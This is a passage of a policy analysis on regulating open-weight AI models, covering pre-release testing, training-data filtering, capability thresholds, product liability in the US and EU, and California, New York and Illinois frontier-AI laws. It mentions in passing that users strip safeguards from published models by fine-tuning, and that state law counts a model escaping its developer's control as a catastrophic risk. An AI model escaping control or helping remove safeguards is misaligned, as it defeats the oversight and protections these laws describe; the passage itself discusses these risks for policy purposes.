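This is the right kind of test for an open model, and it comes close to measuring marginal risk directly. But it covered only two fields, and OpenAI was judging its own product. It also measured only what OpenAI's researchers could get out of the weights in 2025, and someone with better training methods or tools may get more out of them later.

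Another approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that there is less for an attacker to recover. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge through extensive further training. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this as models with safeguards added after training, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. But the models were small by current standards, and a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt or found with a search tool.

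Filtering seems to work less well against hacking. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training before the open release. On the company's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. K3 had solved 33.3%. The effect was likely modest in part because hacking draws on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot had every reason to improve. It is easier to leave out facts about pathogens than to train a model that excels at programming but is bad at finding flaws.

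Moonshot said it aimed to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. By its own measure it succeeded, because DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. This shows a weakness in the marginal-risk test when developers compare their models only with other open models. Once one company has published a dangerous capability, every other company can truthfully say that its own release adds little. K3.1 Pro did not raise the highest open score, yet it was more than twice as capable as the model Moonshot had published three months earlier.

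Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The delay gave defenders some time, but Ament and colleagues could still use the published weights against current Firefox releases.

### What the lag means for a threshold

Any rule that singles out dangerous models needs a threshold, and the amount of computing used in training is a poor substitute for measured ability. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, though it labels that figure speculative. It estimates that Moonshot trained the open-weight Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴, less than a tenth as many. The two models' scores on Epoch AI's index differ by less than two points, well within the margin of error. A threshold of 10²⁵ operations would have covered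 GPT-5 but missed an open model about as capable.

A threshold based on capability would fit the evidence better, if testers assume an attacker has removed the safeguards. It should combine a fixed level of danger with a comparison to other open models, because with the comparison alone, the first reckless release would make all later ones acceptable. Özcan and colleagues found in 2025 that the industry had no common standard for deciding when to publish weights, so one company could release a model that another considered too dangerous.

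When a closed model first shows a dangerous hacking skill, regulators should expect to have about four to seven months before an open model matches it. Defenders can use that time to find vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders first, and according to Fasano and colleagues, they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. But someone still has to fix each flaw and get the fix to users, and the Firefox attack succeeded at that stage.

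A lag of a few months would be far too short to prepare for a new pathogen, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other fields. The lag between closed and open models also depends on what a handful of companies choose to publish, and any one of them could end it by releasing the weights of its best model. Regulators therefore need to have their tests and response ready by the time a closed model reaches the threshold. If they start work only when an open model reaches it, they will have lost the time they had to prepare, and people will already be downloading the weights.

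## Who is liable when a downloaded model causes harm?

Testing before release will miss some dangers, and some developers will publish models despite the dangers they find. When a model then harms someone, a court may have to decide who pays. Much of the relevant law is older than AI and has no compute threshold, so it applies to small models as well as the largest. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes liability as a financial incentive to find risks and build protections before release. Open developers will have that incentive only if courts are willing to trace harm back to them through everyone who later handled the model.

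In a hypothetical case, a company publishes a general-purpose model in January 2027 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. A second firm fine-tunes it on medical texts to advise on drug doses. A cloud host runs the fine-tuned version, and a clinic pays for access. A nurse asks the model about a patient with kidney failure and gets a recommendation for the normal dose. The patient's kidneys clear the drug too slowly, and the patient suffers a permanent injury.

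### Negligence and strict liability

The patient could bring two main kinds of claim. For negligence, the patient has to show that a defendant owed a duty to take reasonable care, failed to take it, and so caused the injury. For strict product liability, the patient has to show that a product was defective when it left the defendant's hands and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the defendant was careless.

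In the United States, both are mostly state law. A developer that cannot keep its model out of any state may have to defend itself under each state's law. These laws differ but do not conflict, because a developer careful enough for the strictest court will normally satisfy the others.

The developer's duty depends largely on whether it could foresee this kind of harm, even if it could not foresee harm at this clinic. A company that advertises its model's scores on medical questions would struggle to claim that it did not expect medical use. It is just as foreseeable that users will remove safeguards, since people have already done so with Llama and Ergo. California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have written a duty of care into statute.

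A developer can foresee a risk and still have acted reasonably, so the patient would have to show that a careful developer would have tested more, warned more clearly, filtered the training data or held the weights back. Industry practice helps define what a careful developer would do. OpenAI attacked its own gpt-oss models before publishing them, and Moonshot removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training. As more companies take such precautions, the others will find it harder to explain why they did not.

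For a strict liability claim, an American court must accept that a model is a product, and courts have often hesitated to treat software as one. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes a shift in recent cases. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let a product liability claim proceed against a chatbot company over a user's suicide, without deciding whether the chatbot was defective. Character Technologies also ran the chatbot itself, so the case is a weak guide to a developer's liability after strangers have altered its model.

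Strict liability traditionally applies to businesses that sell or distribute products. A hobbyist who gives a model away therefore has a good argument that it doesn't apply to them, while a company that gives away weights to attract customers has a weaker one.

To prove that a design was defective, claimants in many states must identify a reasonable alternative that would have been safer. Filtered training data is a better candidate than safeguards a user can remove, at least for dangers like biological weapons, where experiments suggest filtering works. A claimant might also argue that keeping the model closed was the safer design, but a court that accepted this would be treating open release itself as the defect.

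### Causation and the people who come later

The patient must also prove that the injury would not have happened without the defect or carelessness, and that the two are closely enough connected for the law to hold someone liable, a requirement American lawyers call proximate cause. If the original model already gave bad advice about kidney patients and the second firm failed to notice, the developer and the second firm both contributed to the injury. If the fine-tuning introduced the error, the developer has a strong defence.

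Open release helps with this part of the proof. The patient's expert doesn't need the developer's permission to download the original weights, ask the same question and compare the answers. Tracing harm is harder when many parties have handled a model. Nobel and colleagues expect that courts often won't be able to attribute harm to any single actor who controlled how the model was used.

A later crime does not automatically excuse an earlier careless act, and courts commonly consider whether the crime was foreseeable. A developer facing a claim over misuse can still argue that it had given up control of the model, that the criminal's choice broke the causal connection, and that nobody can build permanent safeguards into a model that users are free to change. It can also argue that the criminal would otherwise have used an equally capable open model. The causation requirement can therefore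 protect the second company to publish a dangerous capability better than the first, and the marginal-risk test has the same weakness.

A criminal who misuses a model will seldom have enough money to compensate the victims. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, told American senators that existing law would not do enough to deter malicious and criminal misuse of AI. The economic loss doctrine also generally blocks tort claims for purely financial harm. Someone who lost only money after an attack built with GLM-5.3 might recover nothing from the model's developer, even if a patient who was physically injured could.

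### What a licence can disclaim

Open licences almost always state that the developer supplies the work "as is", without warranty, and accepts no liability. This disclaimer can bind people who accept the licence, but the patient did not accept the licence, so the disclaimer does not defeat the patient's own claim.

The disclaimer may still decide who bears the loss in the end. If the fine-tuning firm compensates the patient and tries to recover the money from the developer, the developer can rely on the disclaimer. A ban on medical use would work similarly. It could support the developer's claim to have given a warning, but it would also show that the developer had foreseen the danger.

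Article 15 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) prevents any contract from limiting a manufacturer's liability to an injured person. A firm that builds a small company's software into a product may agree not to seek reimbursement from that company. For larger developers, the effect of a disclaimer between businesses depends on national law.

### The new European directive

The directive replaces a 1985 law on defective products and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Kimi K3 and Amazon's Ergo came out before that date, so the old law still governs those releases. A medical tool built from K3 and first sold in 2027 would come under the directive. Member states generally may not adopt stricter or looser rules on matters the directive covers, so a developer faces nearly the same product liability law across the Union.

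Article 4 makes software a product, whether customers download it or use it over the internet, and the preamble treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. Information is not a product, and neither is source code by itself. The text never mentions weights, so a developer might argue that a file of numbers is only information. That argument looks weak, because the preamble covers software on the grounds that it can cause damage "through its execution", and people execute models just as they execute other software.

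A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, given how they can be expected to use it. A warning does not stop an otherwise unsafe product from being defective. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but courts can order the defendant to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person need only show that the defect or the causal link is likely, without having to explain how the model works. The court will then presume it unless the defendant proves otherwise.

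Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of non-professional data. The clinic could not recover its own losses, and nobody could claim for discrimination or purely financial harm.

#### The exemption for free software

Article 2(2) exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The preamble describes licences that let anyone run, copy, distribute, study, change and improve the software. It treats supply as commercial when the supplier charges a price, or when the supplier receives personal data in return and uses it for anything other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Supply by non-profit organisations is normally not commercial. Supplying software free of charge is not enough by itself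 to qualify for the exemption, because a company can do so as part of its business.

Ai2, a non-profit, publishes Olmo with its code under Apache 2.0, so it has a strong claim to the exemption. Kimi K3 probably fails both conditions, because its licence restricts large hosts and Moonshot sells access to the model. The exemption is harder to apply to a company that publishes weights under a fully permissive licence and profits only indirectly, through chip sales or reputation. It is also written for software whose source code is openly shared, so a developer that publishes weights and little else may not qualify even if it earns nothing.

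Nobel and colleagues criticise the directive for failing to distinguish developers at a pre-commercial stage from commercial manufacturers. Article 2(2) does make roughly that distinction, though it will be hard to apply to companies that give models away for business reasons.

#### Building a model into a product

Even with the exemption, the patient has someone to sue. A company that builds exempt software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software, and the software's author is not. The fine-tuning firm would therefore be liable for a flaw that came from a non-profit's model.

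If the developer published the model commercially, the patient could also sue the developer as the manufacturer of a defective component. The developer and the firm would then be jointly and severally liable, so the patient could collect the full sum from either, and the two would settle their shares between themselves. The developer would not be liable if it proved that the fault lay in the design of the finished product or in the firm's instructions to the developer.

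#### Substantial modification

A person who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, becomes a manufacturer. Product safety rules may define which changes are substantial. Where they set no threshold, a change has to meet two conditions:

- it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee;
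- it creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the existing one or increases the risk.

Training a general model to recommend doses would plausibly meet both conditions. But if the developer had considered medical fine-tuning in its risk assessment, it would have foreseen the change, which might then not count as substantial. A careful assessment could leave the developer with more responsibility than a careless one would.

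The second firm can avoid liability as a modifier by proving that the damage came from a part of the product its changes did not affect. Fine-tuning can change weights throughout a model, so the firm may struggle to identify an untouched part. Its best evidence would be that the original model gave the same wrong answer.

The directive's definition of control also creates a problem for open developers. A modification is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" it, and the manufacturer remains liable for defects that arise from such modifications after release. An open licence gives everyone advance permission to modify the model. Read literally, the directive could therefore make a developer liable for defects that strangers introduce, and a more permissive licence would widen that liability.

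Legislators who exempted non-commercial free software are unlikely to have intended that result for commercial releases. The preamble also says that a manufacturer does not consent to the integration of another component merely by making it technically possible. But a licence goes further, because it gives express permission. The narrower reading is more sensible, but courts will have to decide whether the wording allows it.

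#### Misuse and negligence claims

A manufacturer's liability for a defective product is not reduced because a third party also contributed to the damage. The preamble gives the example of an attacker who exploits a security flaw. This rule helps victims less when the model works as the attacker wants. A model that writes a working exploit on request may be dangerous, but the victim would still have to persuade a court that it was defective.

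The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier to prove. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Negligence claims, including the patient's claim against the clinic, therefore still fall under the laws of individual member states, which differ.

### Whom the patient could sue

| Party | Under American law | Under the EU directive |
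|---|---|---|
| Developer | Negligence, or strict liability if the court accepts that the model is a product; a strong defence if the fine-tuning caused the error | Liable for a defective component if it published commercially; exempt if the model is free software outside commerce |
| Fine-tuning firm | The most likely defendant, because it chose the medical purpose and could have tested the doses | Liable as manufacturer, including for defects inherited from the model |
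| Host that runs the model | Possibly negligence, if it could foresee and prevent the harm | Liable as manufacturer if it sells the tool under its own name; possibly as importer of a foreign tool; otherwise as distributor if it fails to identify a responsible supplier within a month |
| Clinic | Medical negligence, if it relied on the tool without reasonable checks | Normally outside the directive as a user of the tool; national negligence law applies |

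A website that only stores the weights is harder to sue. The directive covers platforms where consumers buy from traders, but only when the platform appears to be the supplier and cannot name the real one. A site offering free downloads fits that description poorly. Nobel and colleagues suggest that US courts could extend liability to hosts of open models where misuse was foreseeable and preventable, but they warn that this might discourage companies from providing essential services.

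They also propose a "duty to inquire" for users, who would have to review a model's documentation and known vulnerabilities as carefully as the risk warrants. That suits a clinic, which can check a recommended dose against a standard reference. Blaming the clinic for a flaw that only someone with the training data could find would be less fair.

The patient would probably sue the clinic and the fine-tuning firm first. The developer's liability matters most when the fine-tuning firm is bankrupt, or when the altered model came from an anonymous user who can't be traced.

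### American proposals

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in the U.S. Senate in September 2025. The bill would create a federal right to sue AI developers for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about a product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. Victims could also sue for financial harm, which the economic loss doctrine now makes harder. States could keep stronger protections.

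The bill has no clause on open models, so they would fall under its general rules, several of which suit them poorly. A developer would not be strictly liable for harm caused solely by a "substantial modification", but that term covers only changes the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. The Apache 2.0 licence authorises almost any change, so developers who use it could rarely rely on this exception. Amazon forbids users to circumvent Ergo's safeguards, but that might not help it much either, because a company has usually anticipated the changes it forbids.

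The bill would also bar developers from unreasonably limiting their liability through contracts or terms. The disclaimers in nearly every open licence could fall under that ban. The bill has no exemption like the one in the European directive, so a student who published a small model under the MIT licence could be in breach. It would apply to lawsuits over conduct from before it was enacted, so developers could face new claims over models they can no longer recall.

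Foreign developers would have to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers. If a court could not reach the developer, the deployer could be liable in its place. An American clinic that used K3 might then have to pay for Moonshot's mistakes and would have only a right to seek repayment from Moonshot. Even without a ban on Chinese models, that would give businesses a reason to prefer models from developers that American courts can reach.

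Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Trahan's announcement, which Targeted News Service carried, concerns harm caused by developers' own agents, which are systems that use a model to take actions such as sending messages or running code. It is clear whose agents they are when a company's own agents break into another company's computers, but someone unconnected to the developer can also build an agent from downloaded weights. That person then seems a more natural defendant than the developer, though the victim may only be able to find the developer.

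Hawley has also joined Senator Chris Murphy in proposing civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the bill would cover both the operators and the developers of agents. The SAFE AI Act, a separate draft, has its own liability rule for developers.

One proposal deals directly with open weights. The model bill in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, would make a developer that publishes weights strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any later version or use, for five years after release. The bill would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It defines catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant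 disruption of critical infrastructure. It would not help the injured patient. Nor would it help victims of smaller models, which include Kimi K2.5 if Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute is right.

### Should responsibility follow control?

Dries Buytaert (2026), who founded the open-source publishing system Drupal, proposes in *Responsibility follows control* that each party be held responsible for the choices it controlled. Model developers would answer for testing and release, product builders for what a system can do and when it needs a person's approval, and users for deliberate misuse. By the same reasoning, the Drupal project is responsible for handling security flaws properly, but not for somebody using its code for a fraudulent website.

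This works well for the injured patient. The fine-tuning firm chose to offer dose advice, and the clinic decided whether a pharmacist would check it. Both knew more about the patients than the developer did and had a better chance to prevent the injury.

However, a developer that publishes its model chooses to give up control of it. If courts considered only who had control when the harm occurred, a developer could avoid responsibility by publishing. Nobel and colleagues find something close to this in current American law, where publishing a model, the least reversible form of release, may carry the least legal risk. A company can be blamed for failing to stop an attacker if it keeps the model on its own servers, but if it publishes the model, it can say it had no power to stop the attacker.

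Buytaert largely avoids this objection by treating the decision to release as something the developer controls, and concedes that for a sufficiently dangerous model, release could be the last moment when anyone has meaningful control. One of Buytaert's own comparisons supports holding the developer responsible. In many American states, a bar that serves a visibly drunk customer can be liable for harm the customer then causes, even though the bar has no control over the customer's driving. An open developer cannot observe its users as a bartender can, but it can measure what its model would enable the most malicious users to do.

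The principle is therefore sound if courts apply it to each decision as of when it was made. A developer should answer for dangers it could have found before publishing, but not for failing to repair copies it cannot reach. Developers would bear little responsibility for the clinic's mistake. They would bear much more if their model helped someone make a pathogen, because nobody else may have a chance to intervene before the harm.

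The Future of Life Institute's bill takes similar reasoning further by making developers liable even if they tested their models as well as anyone could. Deployers and most other parties would be exempt from this new liability, though victims could still sue them under existing law. This strict liability would spare victims from proving what happened inside a laboratory, but it deters a developer only up to the amount it can pay. A small company facing a claim for billions of dollars would go bankrupt, and most victims would go without compensation.

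For ordinary defects, the Future of Life Institute (2026) proposes a more moderate rule that would treat the developer as the manufacturer unless someone else alters the model in a way that is both substantial and unforeseeable. Changes to open models would rarely be unforeseeable, since developers know that people will fine-tune their models and remove the safeguards.

### Proposed liability shields

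Other proposals would protect developers from lawsuits. The Fulcrum describes a "light-touch" federal framework under which developers would not be responsible when a third party misused their tools. By contrast, the Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would impose a duty on developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

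Protecting developers from liability for misuse makes some sense if they took reasonable care, but blanket protection would be far too broad for open models. Third parties run nearly every copy, so a developer could blame them for almost any serious attack, even if it knew before release that the model could help with one.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act would shield developers from many civil lawsuits if they met disclosure requirements, according to NBC News Clone, a site that adapts NBC's reporting. Doctors, lawyers and other professionals would remain responsible for how they used AI. An open developer could meet a disclosure rule before release as easily as a closed one. However, a patient harmed by a flaw in a model might have a claim only against the clinic that used it, even if the clinic could not have discovered the flaw.

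Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes immunity as a "carrot" that governments can offer developers in return for outside audits and disclosure. The argument for this exchange is that fear of lawsuits encourages secrecy. Nobel and colleagues explain that published safety evaluations and operating records give claimants evidence of negligence, so a developer may prefer to publish its weights and hide its test results. They suggest protecting the transparency that auditors need while penalising the reckless distribution of dangerous components.

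The choice of liability shield matters more if the federal government relies on the courts. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reported in October that the White House preferred lawsuits to new rules for keeping AI safe, although experts doubted that existing law covered agents acting on their own. A broad shield would undermine that policy by blocking the lawsuits it depends on. A narrower one could stop claimants from using a developer's published safety tests as evidence of negligence, unless the tests showed that the developer knew of a serious danger before releasing the weights.

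## What have American states asked of open developers?

Most of what American states have asked of developers applies before release, when open and closed developers can do much the same things. California's legislature tried to go further in August 2024, when it passed Senate Bill 1047 over the objections of many developers of open models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted narrower laws that borrow from it, and Newsom's administration now wants to revive some parts that California dropped.

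### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if training it took more than 10²⁶ operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned such a model would have taken on the same duties if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million on that computing. From 2027 a state agency would have updated the compute thresholds. The dollar thresholds could change only with inflation, so students and small firms would have stayed outside the bill whatever compute thresholds the agency set.

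Developers had to take reasonable care not to produce a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The main examples were mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Before training, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse and write a safety protocol, then publish the protocol with secrets removed. Before release, it had to test the model, record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not release the model. An independent auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

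The definition of critical harm contained a version of the marginal-risk test. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than models above the threshold. A company therefore could not have defended releasing dangerous information by pointing out that a rival's frontier model already supplied it. This would have addressed one weakness of the marginal-risk test, that the first reckless release could be used to justify all later ones, but only among models large enough for the bill to cover.

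The rules on altered copies worried open developers most. The bill would have required the original developer to take reasonable care over "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. Anyone whose fine-tuning fell below the threshold would have had no duties. A person could therefore have spent $200 stripping out a model's safeguards without breaking any rule in the bill, but the company that trained the model would have had to plan for that.

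The bill's definition of a derivative also had an odd gap, because it included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, it missed nearly all the fine-tuning that people do. This would not have helped developers much, because another clause required them to explain how their tests dealt with later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. In 2025, before publishing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI tried to make them as dangerous as it could, which is close to what that clause called for.

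SB 1047's shutdown duty was narrower than its reputation suggested. A developer had to be able to stop training and to stop every copy "controlled by a developer", but the duty didn't cover copies on other people's machines. Cloud companies had to be able to cut off customers who used enough computing to train a covered model, so they could still have cut off some large users of a published model. On shutdown, the final text doesn't support Nobel and colleagues, who read SB 1047 as imposing duties after release that no open developer could meet.

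One continuing duty was a poor fit for open models. A developer had to send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance every year for as long as the model remained in commercial or public use. A closed developer could end that duty by shutting the model down, but an open developer might have had to keep filing for as long as anyone used a copy.

If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, the maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million. The bill would also have voided contract terms that shifted this liability to users, so the disclaimer in an open licence would not have protected the developer.

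### Objections, amendments and the veto

Open developers made many of their objections to earlier, harsher drafts. *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, from the AI Alliance, whose members include IBM and Meta, pointed out that the bill did not explain how a shutdown could work once third parties had downloaded a model. Developers could avoid some duties if they determined, before training a model, that it would have no hazardous capability. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to demonstrate it.

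The Alliance was right about the timing, because nobody can test a model before it exists. Its complaint about fine-tuning is weaker, since a test that ignores fine-tuning underestimates the risk of a published model.

Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, on 8 August. They objected to a requirement that developers give "reasonable assurance" against critical harm, which they considered too vague to certify responsibly. They argued that the maker of a word processor cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. They also thought that the compute threshold would soon be outdated, and that the draft's definition of an open-source model left out many models that developers release with legal or technical limits.

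The comparison with a word processor shows why a guarantee was too much to ask. But the comparison is limited, because a ransom note is just as easy to write by hand, while the bill was about models that supply a rare and dangerous skill. A developer can test whether a model supplies such a skill.

Wiener had already promised to add the $100 million cost test and to limit the shutdown duty to models in the developer's possession, according to Transformer's *Wiener*. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* describes a further round of changes from the perspective of the bill's supporters. Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a standard that courts already use in negligence cases. The $10 million floor for fine-tuning became permanent. A developer would be responsible only for harms that its model had materially enabled, which excluded cases where the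 attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch.

The final text also dropped the definition of open source that Mozilla had criticised and gave the open-source community one of nine seats on a new board that would oversee the thresholds. The bill still did not exempt open models. In its *Statement on SB 1047* (2024), Mozilla warned that the bill might seriously harm open source and asked Newsom to look for alternatives.

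By then the amendments had resolved the objections about shutdown and about small companies that fine-tune models. The ban on unreasonably dangerous releases remained, and in practice it would have been stricter for open models, because their developers could not rely on safeguards that users can remove. The extra strictness reflects a real difference in risk, so it is a poor argument against the bill, but open developers had good reason to notice it.

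In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be equally dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large system's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the system for high-risk purposes. He did not mention open source, but the two objections have opposite implications for open developers. The first would bring more open models under regulation, because many of them are small. The second favours rules on deployers, which the AI Alliance had asked for.

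### The laws that followed

A group of experts that Newsom convened after the veto recommended a lighter approach, and in September 2025 he signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the new law left out the vetoed bill's shutdown duty, duties before training, yearly audits and penalties tied to computing costs. Developers may release whatever they judge safe enough, but the largest ones must publicly explain how they reached that judgement.

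California's SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or started training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and places extra duties on "large" ones, which also have annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates. Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* lists the duties of each group. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a model, stating the model's intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year, and their transparency reports must summarise the catastrophic risk assessments they make under the framework. Every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

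Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do so by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human involvement, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

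New York nearly adopted a tougher law. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that the legislature amend it. She complained in a memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, brought the act close to SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes the removal of the deployment ban as perhaps the most significant change.

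New York kept some features of its own. Large developers must register with the Department of Financial Services, name their main owners and help pay for the programme. The department can write further rules. Universities are exempt when they do academic research, though a non-profit such as Ai2 would not qualify for that exemption.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315. It uses nearly the same definitions and thresholds as the other two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and it bars cities and counties from making AI rules. Its main addition is that large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate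 Frontier AI* gives the penalties and start dates, and *Illinois advances AI safety bill with new oversight requirements* gives the deadline for reporting incidents.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Main target | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | Same, if anyone develops, deploys or operates the model in New York | Closely follows the other two |
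| Publication | Safety framework and transparency report | Same, plus registration with the state | Safety framework; closely follows the other two |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
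| Open weights | No exemption; most duties fit | No exemption; most duties fit, but a developer cannot keep its model out of the state | Duties modelled on the other two; audits fit work done before release |

Congress could still override all three laws. The penalties are small for the companies they target, since a million dollars is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

### How the duties fit published weights

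SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to others for use, modification or copying. Publishing weights clearly meets that definition, so an open developer must publish its transparency report by the day it releases them. It can write the report as easily as a closed developer can. The framework must explain how the company secures its *unreleased* weights, which makes sense for an open developer too, since it may not want anyone to have a model before testing is complete.

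Large developers also write their own frameworks, so a company that publishes weights can promise careful testing before release without promising to monitor downloaded copies. It must then do what it has promised. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking this rule. The group said OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so for its new models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). An open developer that copied a closed company's framework could easily breach the rule, because it would have promised things it cannot do.

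Reporting incidents is harder. California's reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers an incident, and a developer that sees nothing of how people use its model will discover few, so it can comply fully while telling the state very little. One kind of reportable incident is unauthorised access to, or modification of, a model's weights that leads to death or injury. If the licence allows everyone to modify the weights, an attacker who removes the safeguards may not have done anything unauthorised. The developer would then not have to report the incident under that heading, though it might still have to report the harm as a materialised catastrophic risk.

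SB 53 is also less clear than SB 1047 about companies that fine-tune someone else's model. It counts the operations in the original training run together with those in later modifications. If a startup downloads a model that took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train and adapts it for a few thousand dollars, the result is above the threshold. The startup could arguably count as a frontier developer that owes a transparency report, even though the original developer did almost all of the training. SB 1047's $10 million floor would have prevented this. The practical risk is small for now, because California's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

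New York's law applies if anyone operates the model in the state, and an open developer can't prevent that. But it expressly lets a large developer argue that another person caused the harm, which is the defence an open developer is most likely to need.

Illinois's audits should cause open developers little trouble. An auditor can check that the company ran the tests its framework describes and reviewed the results before releasing the model, but could learn much less about what happened to the model afterwards.

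Few open developers owe these duties. By Epoch AI's estimates, neither Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 nor even OpenAI's GPT-5 reached the threshold. These laws place little burden on most open models mainly because the models fall below it, and a developer that trains efficiently can publish a fairly dangerous model without filing anything.

In *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day need further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year. According to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, it must take advice from the open-source community, among others, and consider whether outsiders could verify that a developer is covered. It can only make recommendations, so the threshold stays at 10²⁶ until the legislature changes it.

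### An age check for volunteers

Two other California laws caused more serious problems for open developers, although neither is about catastrophic risk. The first, the Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025 (AB 1043), requires operating system providers to ask for a user's age or birth date at account setup and to pass the user's age range to applications. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) explains that this suits Apple's iOS or Microsoft's Windows, where one company controls the product and its accounts. But volunteers maintain many versions of Linux, the free operating system, and some of those versions have no central accounts.

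The law also seemed to make people who contributed code responsible for the age check. Open-source organisations, developers and users warned that small projects might have to stop serving people in the affected states.

Legislators responded with AB 1856, which clarifies that the duties apply to complete operating systems and stand-alone consumer applications, not to the components inside them. The bill also excludes from the definition of "operating system provider" anyone who distributes the software under a licence that lets recipients copy, redistribute and modify it. Colorado took a similar approach in its own age law.

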